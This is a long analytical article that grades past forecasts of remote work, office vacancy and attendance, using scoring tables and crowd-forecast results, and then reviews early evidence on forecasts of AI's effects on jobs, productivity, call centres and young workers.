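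A probability would have been more useful than either rule. After 55 years without a jump, Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a chance of 1 ÷ (55 + 2), or just under 2%, for the next year. Over ten years it gives about 15%. The estimate is crude because it treats 2019 like 1965 and ignores everything that had happened to computers in between. But a company signing a ten-year office lease in 2019 would have done better to assume a 15% chance of a jump than none.

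## Which forecasters and methods did best?

Very few people attached probabilities to their forecasts about offices, so we can compare most forecasts only by their grades for direction, size and timing. The table below covers 24 forecasts, including four that we haven't discussed yet.

In 2023 CBRE expected office vacancy to peak at about 19.7% in late 2024, according to CFO Dive. That forecast counts as right by either figure in Facilities Dive, a record 20.1% for the first half of 2024 or a CBRE rate of 19% for the third quarter. In July 2023 Fortune (2023) quoted John Gates, an executive at JLL, who expected attendance to return to its pre-pandemic level "about a year from now". Forrester's *Predictions 2025* described hybrid work as "here to stay". On Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, casens (2021) asked *When will US office workplace occupancy reach >50% of pre-pandemic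 levels?* Users' median estimate was 21 December 2022.

| Forecaster | Method | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey academics: Barrero and colleagues, 2020 | Employers' plans | 20% of workdays at home | 2022 onward | 26% | Right | Close | Right |
| Survey academics: Bloom, 2023 | Survey trend | Share flat at 28% | 2026 | 26% | Right | Right | Right |
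| Survey academics: Bloom, 2023 | Opinion about technology | Slow rise from 2026 | None | Falling so far | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Survey academics: Bloom and Davis, 2025 | Executives' plans for their own firms | Share down 0.4 points | Early 2026 | Small fall | Right | Close | Right |
| Academic modellers: Gupta and colleagues | Structural model | New York offices lose 46% | 2029–30 | US offices down 34% since 2022 | Right | Unresolved | Unresolved |
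| Executives, May 2020 | Plans for their own firms | 18% of workdays at home | None | 20% | Right | Right | Unresolved |
| Executives, February 2021 | Plans for their own firms | 15% of workdays at home | None | 20% | Right | Wrong | Unresolved |
| Executives: KPMG, 2023 | General opinion | Full return to the office | End of 2026 | Half of graduates at home weekly | Right | Wrong | Unresolved |
| Hiring managers: Upwork, 2020 | General opinion | 22.9% fully remote | 2025 | 12% | Right | Wrong | Right |
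| Company economist: Ozimek, 2020 | Households' plans | 14 to 23 million people move | October 2021 | 4.9 million by 2022 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Research firm: Capital Economics, June 2023 | Income forecast, comparison with malls | Office values down 35% | End of 2025 | Down 35% | Right | Right | Right |
| Research firm: Capital Economics, December 2023 | Same, with higher interest rates | Down more than 40% | End of 2025 | Down 35% | Right | Close | Right |
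| Research firm: Moody's, March 2024 | Market forecast | Values down 26% | End of 2025 | Little further fall | Close | Wrong | Wrong |
| Research firm: Moody's, June 2024 | Market forecast | Vacancy peaks at 24% | Early 2026 | 21% | Right | Close | Unresolved |
| Property firm: CBRE, 2023 | Market forecast | Vacancy peaks at 19.7% | Late 2024 | 19 to 20.1% | Right | Right | Right |
| Property firm: Cushman & Wakefield, 2023 | Space per worker and job growth | 18% vacancy | 2030 | 19.8% so far | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
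| Property firm: JLL, 2023 | Employers' mandates | Attendance back to normal | Mid-2024 | About half of normal | Close | Wrong | Wrong |
| Property data firm: CoStar, 2025 | Market forecast | Tenants give up 4 million sq ft | Mid-2026 | They add 17 million | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Security firm: Kastle's chairman, 2022 | Opinion, own data | Attendance levels off at 60% | None | About 50% in 2023 | Right | Close | Unresolved |
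| Consultancy: McKinsey, 2021 | Feasibility count | 20 to 25% could work at home 3+ days | None | 12 to 38% do | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Consultancy: Forrester | General opinion | Hybrid work stays | 2025 | It stayed | Right | Unresolved | Right |
| Commentator: Altucher, 2020 | Narrative | New York is dead forever | None | Population down 2.5% | Right | Unresolved | Unresolved |
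| Commentator: Seinfeld, 2020 | Narrative | New York will be back | None | Half the loss recovered | Right | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Platform: Metaculus, 2022 | Combined estimates | Offices half as full as before | 21 December 2022 | Early 2023 | Right | – | Close |

The forecasters got the direction right in 18 of the 21 cases where we can grade it. They did much worse on size, with four right, five close and seven wrong. We can't grade the timing of 11 of the forecasts, mostly because the forecaster named no date.

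A correct direction is worth little by itself. Altucher and Seinfeld both get credit for one, although Seinfeld wrote his article to contradict Altucher's.

The survey-based academics have the best grades, but the groups answered different questions. CoStar has the worst grades in the table, yet its forecast missed by only 21 million square feet, about 0.3% of occupied space. If CoStar had stated the same forecast as total occupied space, its size would count as right.

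### Six ways to predict one number

Comparing methods on a single question is fairer. In 2020, someone predicting what share of workdays Americans would work from home could have used any of these figures.

| Method | Figure | Difference from 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything returns to 2019 | 5% | −21 points |
| Executives' plans for their own firms | 18% | −8 points |
| Employers' plans, as their workers reported them | 20% | −6 points |
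| Feasibility count, read as a forecast | 37% | +11 points |
| What workers wanted | 44% | +18 points |
| Everything stays as in April 2020 | About 50% | +24 points |

Employers' plans predicted remote work most accurately. They probably did better than workers' wishes because employers had the final say, and better than the count of jobs that could be done at home because employers had already decided which of those jobs they would allow there.

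Plans aren't always a good guide, though. Upwork's surveys suggest that by 2022 people had made only about a tenth of the remote-work moves they were planning in October 2020. (About three quarters of the 4.9 million movers in the first table had already moved by that October.) Plans are probably better evidence when they are to continue something than when they are to start it. Employers were mostly planning to let people keep working remotely, whereas the movers would have had to find a home, pay for it and leave.

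General opinion did badly whenever it included a number, and otherwise it mostly predicted no change. In December 2024, Pringle (2024) reported in *Amazon and AT&T want an end to remote work* that economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Pennsylvania thought hybrid work would last. They were right. Fortune (2026) put the share of people working at home at least part of the time at 22.3% in January 2026 and 22% in February, close to the previous year's level. But a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate.

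The record doesn't show whether structural models are worth their complexity. The main test of the model by Gupta and colleagues won't come until 2029. Capital Economics got the number right with a simpler forecast, but part of its reasoning was wrong, so its success is weak evidence for simple methods.

The average of the six figures in the table is 29%, which is closer to the outcome than any single figure. Much of that is luck, because three of the figures are too low and three too high, and another list would have a different average. But errors in opposite directions do cancel when forecasts are averaged, and forecasting platforms rely on this.

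### What the forecasting platforms predicted

A forecasting platform combines many people's probabilities for the same question into one crowd forecast. Each question has rules, set in advance, for deciding the answer. For questions with several possible answers, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all of them. This score runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question it is twice what the earlier formula would give.

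In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US office vacancy rate for the fourth quarter* (2021), 54 people predicted the rate that Colliers would report for the end of 2022. (Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site run by a company that Tetlock helped to found.) The final crowd forecast gave a 10% chance to a rate between 12.5 and 14%, 53% to a rate between 14 and 15.5%, and 37% to one between 15.5 and 17%. Colliers reported 15.7%, so the score is

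Brier = 0.10² + 0.53² + (1 − 0.37)² = 0.69

Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the five answers a 20% chance would have scored 0.80, which puts the crowd's skill at just 0.14. That figure understates how close the crowd came, because the formula gives no credit for favouring the neighbouring answer, and the rate was only 0.2 points over the boundary between the two.

The question for the third quarter of 2023 was simpler. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the US office vacancy rate in the third quarter of 2023* (2023), 29 people gave an 80% chance that the vacancy rate reported by Colliers would be at least 16.5%. The rate was already 16.4% when the question opened, with about three weeks of the quarter left. GlobeSt (2023) reported a third-quarter rate of 16.7%.

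The crowd may have done worse in 2024. At one point, forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US office vacancy rate for Q3 2024* (2024) gave a 49.6% chance to a rate of 16.5 to 17.5% and a 24.7% chance to one of 17.5 to 18.5%. Colliers' rate was 17.5% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Statista's *Commerical real estate*, and a record 18.4% by the second quarter of 2025, according to Dixon's *US Office Vacancy Rates Still Climbing, Colliers Says* (2025). If the rate rose steadily in between, the crowd put only about a quarter of its probability on the correct range and would have scored 0.84.

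In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the office vacancy rate for the Greater Toronto Area* (2021), a crowd of 37 people correctly predicted that the rate would rise. It was 8.5% when the question opened, and they gave a 72% chance that it would be 9 to 11% at the end of 2022, which it was.

Good Judgment Open's crowd did badly on San Francisco. In *Will the San Francisco, California, office vacancy rate be under 35.0%* (2025), 23 people gave a 61% chance that Cushman & Wakefield's rate for the third quarter of 2025 would be 35% or more. The rate had risen from 33.0% to 34.7% in a year and would have passed 35% if the trend had continued. It stayed below 35%, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was 30.1%, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *San Francisco Office Q2 2026* (2026). The crowd missed the market's turn, which AI companies helped cause, much as CoStar missed the national turn that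 summer.

After Amazon ordered its staff back to the office in September 2024, 53 people forecast on Good Judgment Open's *How many of the tech companies among Alphabet (Google), Apple, Meta (Facebook)* (2024). They gave a 94% chance that none of five other technology giants would announce a full-time return before the end of the year, and none did. A much smaller crowd seems to have reacted more strongly to the same news. Manifold's *Will everyone “Return To Office” (RTO) in 2025?* (2024), a play-money market with 13 traders, at one point gave a 30% chance that under 10% of American workers would be hybrid or remote in 2025. The share would have had to halve from about 20% in 2023, but it was nearly 22% in 2025.

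One of Metaculus's two questions about the return to the office asked when offices would pass half their pre-pandemic occupancy, and 34 people answered it. Fortune reported a high of 50.4% in Kastle's data for the week of 23 January 2023, about a month after the crowd's median estimate. But a Fortune article from July 2023 mentions only one week above half, in early June, which would put the crowd's estimate more than five months too early.

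Even the shorter miss is less impressive than it looks, because the question's range of dates ended on 28 December 2022. The crowd's middle estimate was just a week before that, so it gave nearly even odds to a date beyond the range. CommercialSearch cites Cushman & Wakefield's view that typical office occupancy before the pandemic was only about 60%, so half of the earlier level means about 30% of people were in the office.

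In Metaculus' *Will the majority of companies in the United States offer remote* (2023), 38 people gave a 72% chance that most American companies would offer remote or hybrid work in 2025. Most did, judging by Flex Index's *Flex Report Q2 2025* (2025), which found that 33% required full-time office attendance. The forecasters could reasonably have been more confident, since *Flex Report Q4 2024* (2024) had already found that 68% offered some choice of location. But Flex Index also finds that 70% of firms with fewer than 500 employees are fully flexible, which suggests that it counts few restaurants or repair shops. Including them might have changed the answer.

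The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked twice what share of job advertisements for software engineers would allow remote work. In *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2020), 73 people gave a 57% chance that the share would be more than 9% in the third quarter of 2020, but it was between 7 and 9%. The question opened on 17 August, when the quarter was already half over. In *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2021), 146 people erred in the opposite direction. They gave a 63% chance that the share would be 9.5% or less in the third quarter of 2021, but it was between 9.5 and 12%.

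The largest crowd of forecasters had one of the easiest questions. In Good Judgment Open's *Before 4 June 2021, will the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics* (2020), 237 people gave a 3% chance that the ONS would report the share of people working exclusively from home as below 20% by that date. They were right to think it unlikely, but the ONS put the share at 14% in the spring of 2022.

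| Question | Forecasters | Chance given to the correct answer | Brier score | Score for an even spread | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK home working, June 2021 | 237 | 97% | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Technology firms' return orders, end of 2024 | 53 | 94% | 0.007 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Toronto vacancy, end of 2022 | 37 | 72% | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| US vacancy, third quarter of 2023 | 29 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
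| Most US firms offer remote or hybrid work, 2025 | 38 | 72% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| US vacancy, end of 2022 | 54 | 37% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Remote software jobs, 2021 | 146 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| Remote software jobs, 2020 | 73 | 25% | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| San Francisco vacancy, third quarter of 2025 | 23 | 39% | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.49 |

Over all nine questions, the crowds' skill was 0.39, but this is measured against an even spread, which is a weak baseline. For six of the questions we know how things stood when they opened, so we can also test the rule "nothing changes". That rule gives the correct answer for three of them (Britain, the technology firms and San Francisco). The crowds did only slightly better, with their favourite answer correct for four.

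Most of these questions were also easier than the forecasts in the first table because their deadlines were closer. The technology question ran for less than three months, and the final crowd forecasts for office vacancy came when the quarter was almost over. Barrero and colleagues forecast at least a year ahead, and Upwork's hiring managers forecast five years ahead. Metaculus has a longer-range question that should be a better test, on what share of employed people will work at home on an average day in 2030. Its 27 forecasters expect 35.1%.

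Careful resolution criteria can fail too. Good Judgment Open's *What percentage of US job postings on LinkedIn* (2022) relied on LinkedIn's search page to count hybrid and remote postings. The organizers had tested the search repeatedly, but after the question opened, the search began returning very different results to people outside the United States, and the organizers had to cancel the question.

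### Did forecasters err towards their own interests?

Property firms earn more when companies want offices, and Upwork earns more when people work remotely. If these interests influenced the forecasts, property firms should have overestimated office work and Upwork should have underestimated it.

Property firms overestimated office attendance. When attendance was 26% of normal, CBRE (2021) expected a significant rebound by that summer, and 45% of the Americans who answered its survey expected their offices to reopen fully by the third quarter. CommercialSearch reported that attendance was 34% in mid-September, after the Delta variant had slowed the return. JLL thought attendance might pass 80% on midweek days in late 2023, but it stayed near half. Mark Ein, chairman of Kastle, which sells security systems for office buildings, told GlobeSt (2022) that people who came back would "realize that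 they need to be there". His forecast was about ten points too high. Upwork overestimated both fully remote work and moves out of town.

All five errors were in the direction that suited the forecaster's business. If business interests made no difference and the errors were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. But the errors were related, since two came from Upwork and the other three all concerned how fast people would return to the same offices.

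Vacancy forecasts don't fit the pattern. CBRE correctly predicted a higher vacancy rate in 2023, and CoStar's forecast in 2025 was too gloomy. In September 2022 the Mortgage Bankers Association, whose members lend against offices, warned that tenants could give up 145 million square feet in two years, according to GlobeSt (2022). Colliers counted more than 70 million given up in the four quarters to September 2023, about half the total in half the time. Perhaps property firms are more careful about vacancy because they publish the rate every quarter, and clients would soon notice an overly optimistic forecast. The firms can also earn money when vacancy rises, by helping tenants to move or owners to convert their buildings.

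Some forecasters with no obvious financial interest made the same mistakes. The chief executives KPMG surveyed expected a full return even though most of them don't own office towers, and the RAND crowd overestimated remote software jobs in 2020. Daniel Ismail, an analyst at Green Street without a strong stake, did better on attendance. In August 2021 he thought average occupancy might never return to its old level (Ali, 2021, *Will Office Occupancy Ever Return To Its Pre-pandemic Average?*). He has been right so far, though a forecast that hedged is hard to get wrong.

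### Larger studies of expert forecasts

Studies of expert forecasting cover many more questions than the office forecasts do. In the best-known, Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 experts made tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics over roughly two decades. They were rarely more accurate than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ones. Altucher's argument about internet speed seems to rest on one big idea, but a single essay isn't enough to judge his general ability as a forecaster.

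Two studies from 2023 tested social scientists' forecasts for the pandemic period. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) ran two forecasting tournaments. Teams received monthly American data from January 2017 onward on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams predicted each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams used newer data to predict the last six of those months.

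Grossmann and colleagues compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple rules (the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend). The scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, although they did better on a few measures, most clearly life satisfaction.

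About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and they were less accurate than the teams that used past data. Simple models also did better than complicated ones. These results fit the record of office forecasts fairly well, since a survey of employers' plans did better there than general opinion. Winning once was weak evidence of skill, since only one of the top teams in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second.

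The tournaments also show that a short horizon doesn't always make forecasting easier. In the first, errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six, because several measures jumped early in the pandemic and then drifted back. New information mattered more than the length of the horizon. For November 2020 to April 2021, the forecasts teams made in May 2020 had an average error of 2.54, compared with 1.99 for those they made in October. (An error of 1 equals the usual pre-pandemic error from assuming that next month will be like this one.) The RAND crowd had a very short horizon in 2020 but no current data, and it did worse than an even spread.

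Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, studied the less formal predictions that experts make to journalists. They collected 719 statements about the pandemic that 213 psychologists made in the news from March to May 2020. More than a quarter were outside the speaker's field, and 47% came with no justification. Only 21% of the justifications given cited research.

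In April and May 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, and 394 other Americans whether measures such as depression, loneliness and violent crime would rise or fall. The scientists were right 50.5% of the time after six months, about the same as chance, and 35.1% of the time after a year, when data were available for only five measures. They were no better than the public. On depression, 89% were right at six months but only 9% at a year, so most seem to have expected a lasting increase and not a recovery.

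That is far below the 18 out of 21 for offices. The difference probably comes more from the questions than from the forecasters. Loneliness could easily have risen or fallen, but home working had little room to fall below its 2019 level. The scientists who predicted the right direction also tended to overestimate the size of the change, as Upwork's hiring managers did.

Studies of crowds are more encouraging. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes tournaments that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015, with hundreds of questions. The Good Judgment Project, one of the five university groups that took part, used volunteers from all over the world. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* reports that its members achieved exceptionally good calibration. They were trained, worked in teams and received regular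 feedback, advantages that few people who comment on offices have. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) had 562 volunteers answer 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. The combined forecast was well calibrated and beat every individual forecaster.

### How much independent evidence is there?

The office forecasts offer much less evidence than a table of 24 rows suggests, because one pandemic decided almost all of them. Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of unrelated forecasts that would carry the same information:

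effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasts and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which ranges from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. For 20 forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 20 forecasts are worth | 100 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
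| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Collecting more forecasts of the same event hardly helps, because the forecasts are correlated. If the correlation between them is 0.5, even a million provide no more information than two uncorrelated forecasts.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure surely differs from pair to pair. KPMG's executives underestimated home working and Upwork's hiring managers overestimated it, so their errors partly offset each other. But Bloom and his colleagues made four of the forecasts in the table, and the outcomes for most of those four come from their own survey, so the errors could be very closely related.

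We have the equivalent of only two or three independent results, too few to tell whether academics are better forecasters than property firms or were just luckier with this pandemic. The evidence for using data over intuition is stronger because Grossmann and colleagues found the same thing with different people and measures, although their tournaments covered the same pandemic. The 61 disease questions probably provide more independent evidence about crowds than all the office questions together, since an Ebola outbreak and a flu season have little to do with each other.

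## How have forecasts of AI's economic effects done so far?

Few forecasts about AI and the economy have reached their deadlines, so we can't yet grade most of them. Some of the most quoted numbers about AI are estimates of what is feasible, not forecasts, much like the 2020 count of jobs that people could do from home. Journalists have often reported these AI estimates as predictions of job losses.

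### Two older predictions

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. With machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine job characteristics such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being computerised, and they classed those above 70% as high risk.

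The probability concerned what computers would be technically able to do, over an unspecified period that Frey and Osborne thought might be a decade or two. They said they weren't estimating how many jobs would actually be lost. Press reports often turned the 47% into a forecast that machines would take almost half of all jobs within 20 years. Even L.E.K. Consulting's *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think* presents their figure for call centre work, more than 95%, as a probability "over the next 20 years", a firmer deadline than the original.

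We can't yet tell whether Frey and Osborne's estimate was right about direction, size or timing. We can check their ranking of occupations, and the results look mixed. They rated call centre work among the easiest to automate, but gave application software developers only about a 4% probability of automation. Much of today's evidence that AI is changing work comes from those two occupations.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong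 about the timing but not the direction.

That defence may hold for reading scans, but not for radiologists' jobs, which also include advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and taking responsibility for the diagnosis. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school in the United States, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would have had almost no new radiologists after 2021.

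### How exposure estimates work

Most later studies of AI and jobs start from an exposure estimate, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers take a list of the occupation's tasks, usually from the same government database that Dingel and Neiman used for home working. They or an AI model rate each task, and then they average the ratings:

exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of the job × how far AI can do the task)

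Suppose half the work in a customer service job is answering routine questions, which AI can do fully. Another 20% is approving refunds, which it can half do, and the remaining 30% is calming angry customers, which it can't do. The job's exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6.

That doesn't mean 60% of these workers will lose their jobs. The calculation leaves out what the AI costs, whether employers will adopt it, whether customers will accept it, and whether cheaper service will bring in more calls. It also treats a job as a set of separate tasks, although the person who answers a routine question may also notice that the customer is about to leave.

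Other measures fill some of these gaps. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes two: one combines exposure with workers' ability to find other jobs, and Anthropic builds the other from records of how people use its AI system, Claude. Observed use is better evidence than a guess about what AI could do, but these records cover only one company's customers.

Metaculus forecasters sometimes disagree with the exposure ratings. Teachers score high on exposure, but forecasters expect their number to decline only mildly because parents and schools want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers score low because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to replace more of them by 2035.

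People in business often make the same kind of claim. Improve the News' *Will AI replace more than 25% of white-collar jobs* quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who said in March 2026 that from about 2030 AI will be capable of doing 80% of all jobs. Because this is a claim about what AI will be able to do, no employment figure could prove it wrong.

### Forecasts of productivity

In March 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and many headlines reported those jobs as lost or replaced. The same report forecast that AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years. It also forecast that AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over the ten years after businesses widely adopt it, so that forecast has no fixed deadline.

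Goldman Sachs's estimate of job losses is much lower than 300 million. In March 2026, according to Improve the News, the bank expected AI to displace 6 to 7% of workers over a transition of around ten years. In a workforce of about 160 million Americans, that would be roughly 1 million people a year. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people a year, so even if the forecast is right, the effect could be hard to see in national figures.

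Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower estimate of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula is short:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. He then assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He took an average labor cost saving of 27% from experiments on writing and customer support. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

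The 23% is probably the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, not of the chatbots and agents people now use, and it depends on costs that have been falling fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient every year. As with forecasts of office demand, errors in the inputs multiply. Doubling Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the cost saving would make the gain eight times larger, or about 0.55 percentage points a year.

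Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, list several other estimates, and the table adds Goldman Sachs's.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Wharton budget model | About 0.15 points | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.6 points | 2.5 to 6% |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 4 to 14% |
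| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points | 5 to 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 points | 16% |

(The measures differ slightly. Some are for output per worker and others for total factor productivity, the growth that extra labor and equipment can't explain.)

The highest forecast is about 20 times the lowest, but all six are in the same direction. Acemoglu's forecast would be hard to confirm because annual productivity growth often moves by a whole percentage point for other reasons. A large, lasting jump could show that his forecast was too low, but national statistics could not distinguish his 0.07 points from zero.

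### Output so far

AI has already changed how much companies invest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve forecasting model to estimate how much that spending adds to American output. Furman compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but Furman estimated that it had raised American output by only about 0.3%.

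Most of the difference is imports, which don't count towards GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra investment came from abroad, which leaves 1.3% × 25%, or about 0.3%. The rise in share prices during the boom also makes people spend more, and including that spending brings the total to 0.6%. Furman warns that this estimate comes from one model and that the effect could partly reverse if the boom ends.

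None of this tests the forecasts by Goldman Sachs or Acemoglu, because Furman measured how building data centres affects the economy, not what businesses gain by using AI. Furman sees only "debatable and not large" signs of those gains. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve agree, finding that most of the recent pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposing argument that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies are starting to benefit from earlier investment. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. When a company adopts a new technology, it first spends time and money on training and reorganisation, which lowers its measured productivity, and the gains come later. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, also uses the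 J-curve to explain why AI's effect on productivity may be hard to see at first, while AI investment is already raising memory chip prices.

The J-curve is plausible, but it makes forecasts hard to test unless they include a date for the upturn, because weak productivity fits the early part of the curve and strong productivity fits the later part. The timing reported by Carollo and colleagues makes it harder to credit AI with all of the recent improvement.

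### Call centres

Customer support is one of the best places to look for job losses, because chatbots can do much of the work. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said customer support would be "totally gone" but gave no date.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, gives some support for the predicted direction. The workforce data firm found that global call centre headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the past eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then stalled or declined while the other office jobs kept growing. That comparison makes a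 general slowdown a less likely explanation, though it can't rule out other changes specific to call centres.

Yet the Philippines, one of the main countries for outsourced support, added jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related business services there grew by about 60,000 workers in 2025, to 1.68 million. The figures come from the industry's own association. The industry had hoped for faster growth and has cut its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing sector from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million.

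Both sets of figures can be right. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, and companies there may be moving work abroad as well as automating it. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI translation could make it easier to trade labor across borders. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%.

Whether AI reduces the number of jobs also depends on how much extra work it brings in:

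change in jobs = (1 + growth in work) ÷ (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1

The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. With that gain, employment falls by almost 9% if the number of problems grows by 5%. If the number grows by 25%, perhaps because clients move more of their work to the Philippines, employment rises by almost 9%. A forecaster who knew exactly how much AI would raise each worker's productivity could still be wrong about whether employment would rise or fall.

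### More code, but less extra software

Programmers' output has risen sharply by some measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. But managers were watching the number of proposed changes, so developers could have met the target partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

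Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared activity with finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan (September 2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The two figures would be consistent if, for example, writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so a team can release 30% more. A forecast that releases would rise by 180%, as the code did, would have been six times too high.

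### Young workers

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. He also suggested that it could push overall unemployment to 10 to 20%. He set an end date, May 2030, but gave no probability, saying only that these things "could" happen. If entry-level office jobs were disappearing at a constant percentage rate that would halve them by May 2030, about a fifth would be gone by now, though the losses needn't be steady.

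*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of an effect on young workers. It uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for company-wide changes. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 13%. Experienced workers' employment was stable, and the falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help with it.

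The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses data up to June, still found young people in jobs exposed to AI falling behind, mainly because companies were hiring fewer of them, according to The Straits Times. The paper describes these results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) leave out that caution. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the paper, also seems more confident in an interview about the entry-level decline, *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

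Earlier in 2026, Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that unemployment among recent college graduates could reach its highest level in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) did not find such a rise in the government's monthly labor force survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high for the summer, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly either.

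| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | American payrolls to September 2025 | 16% relative fall for ages 22 to 25 in exposed jobs |
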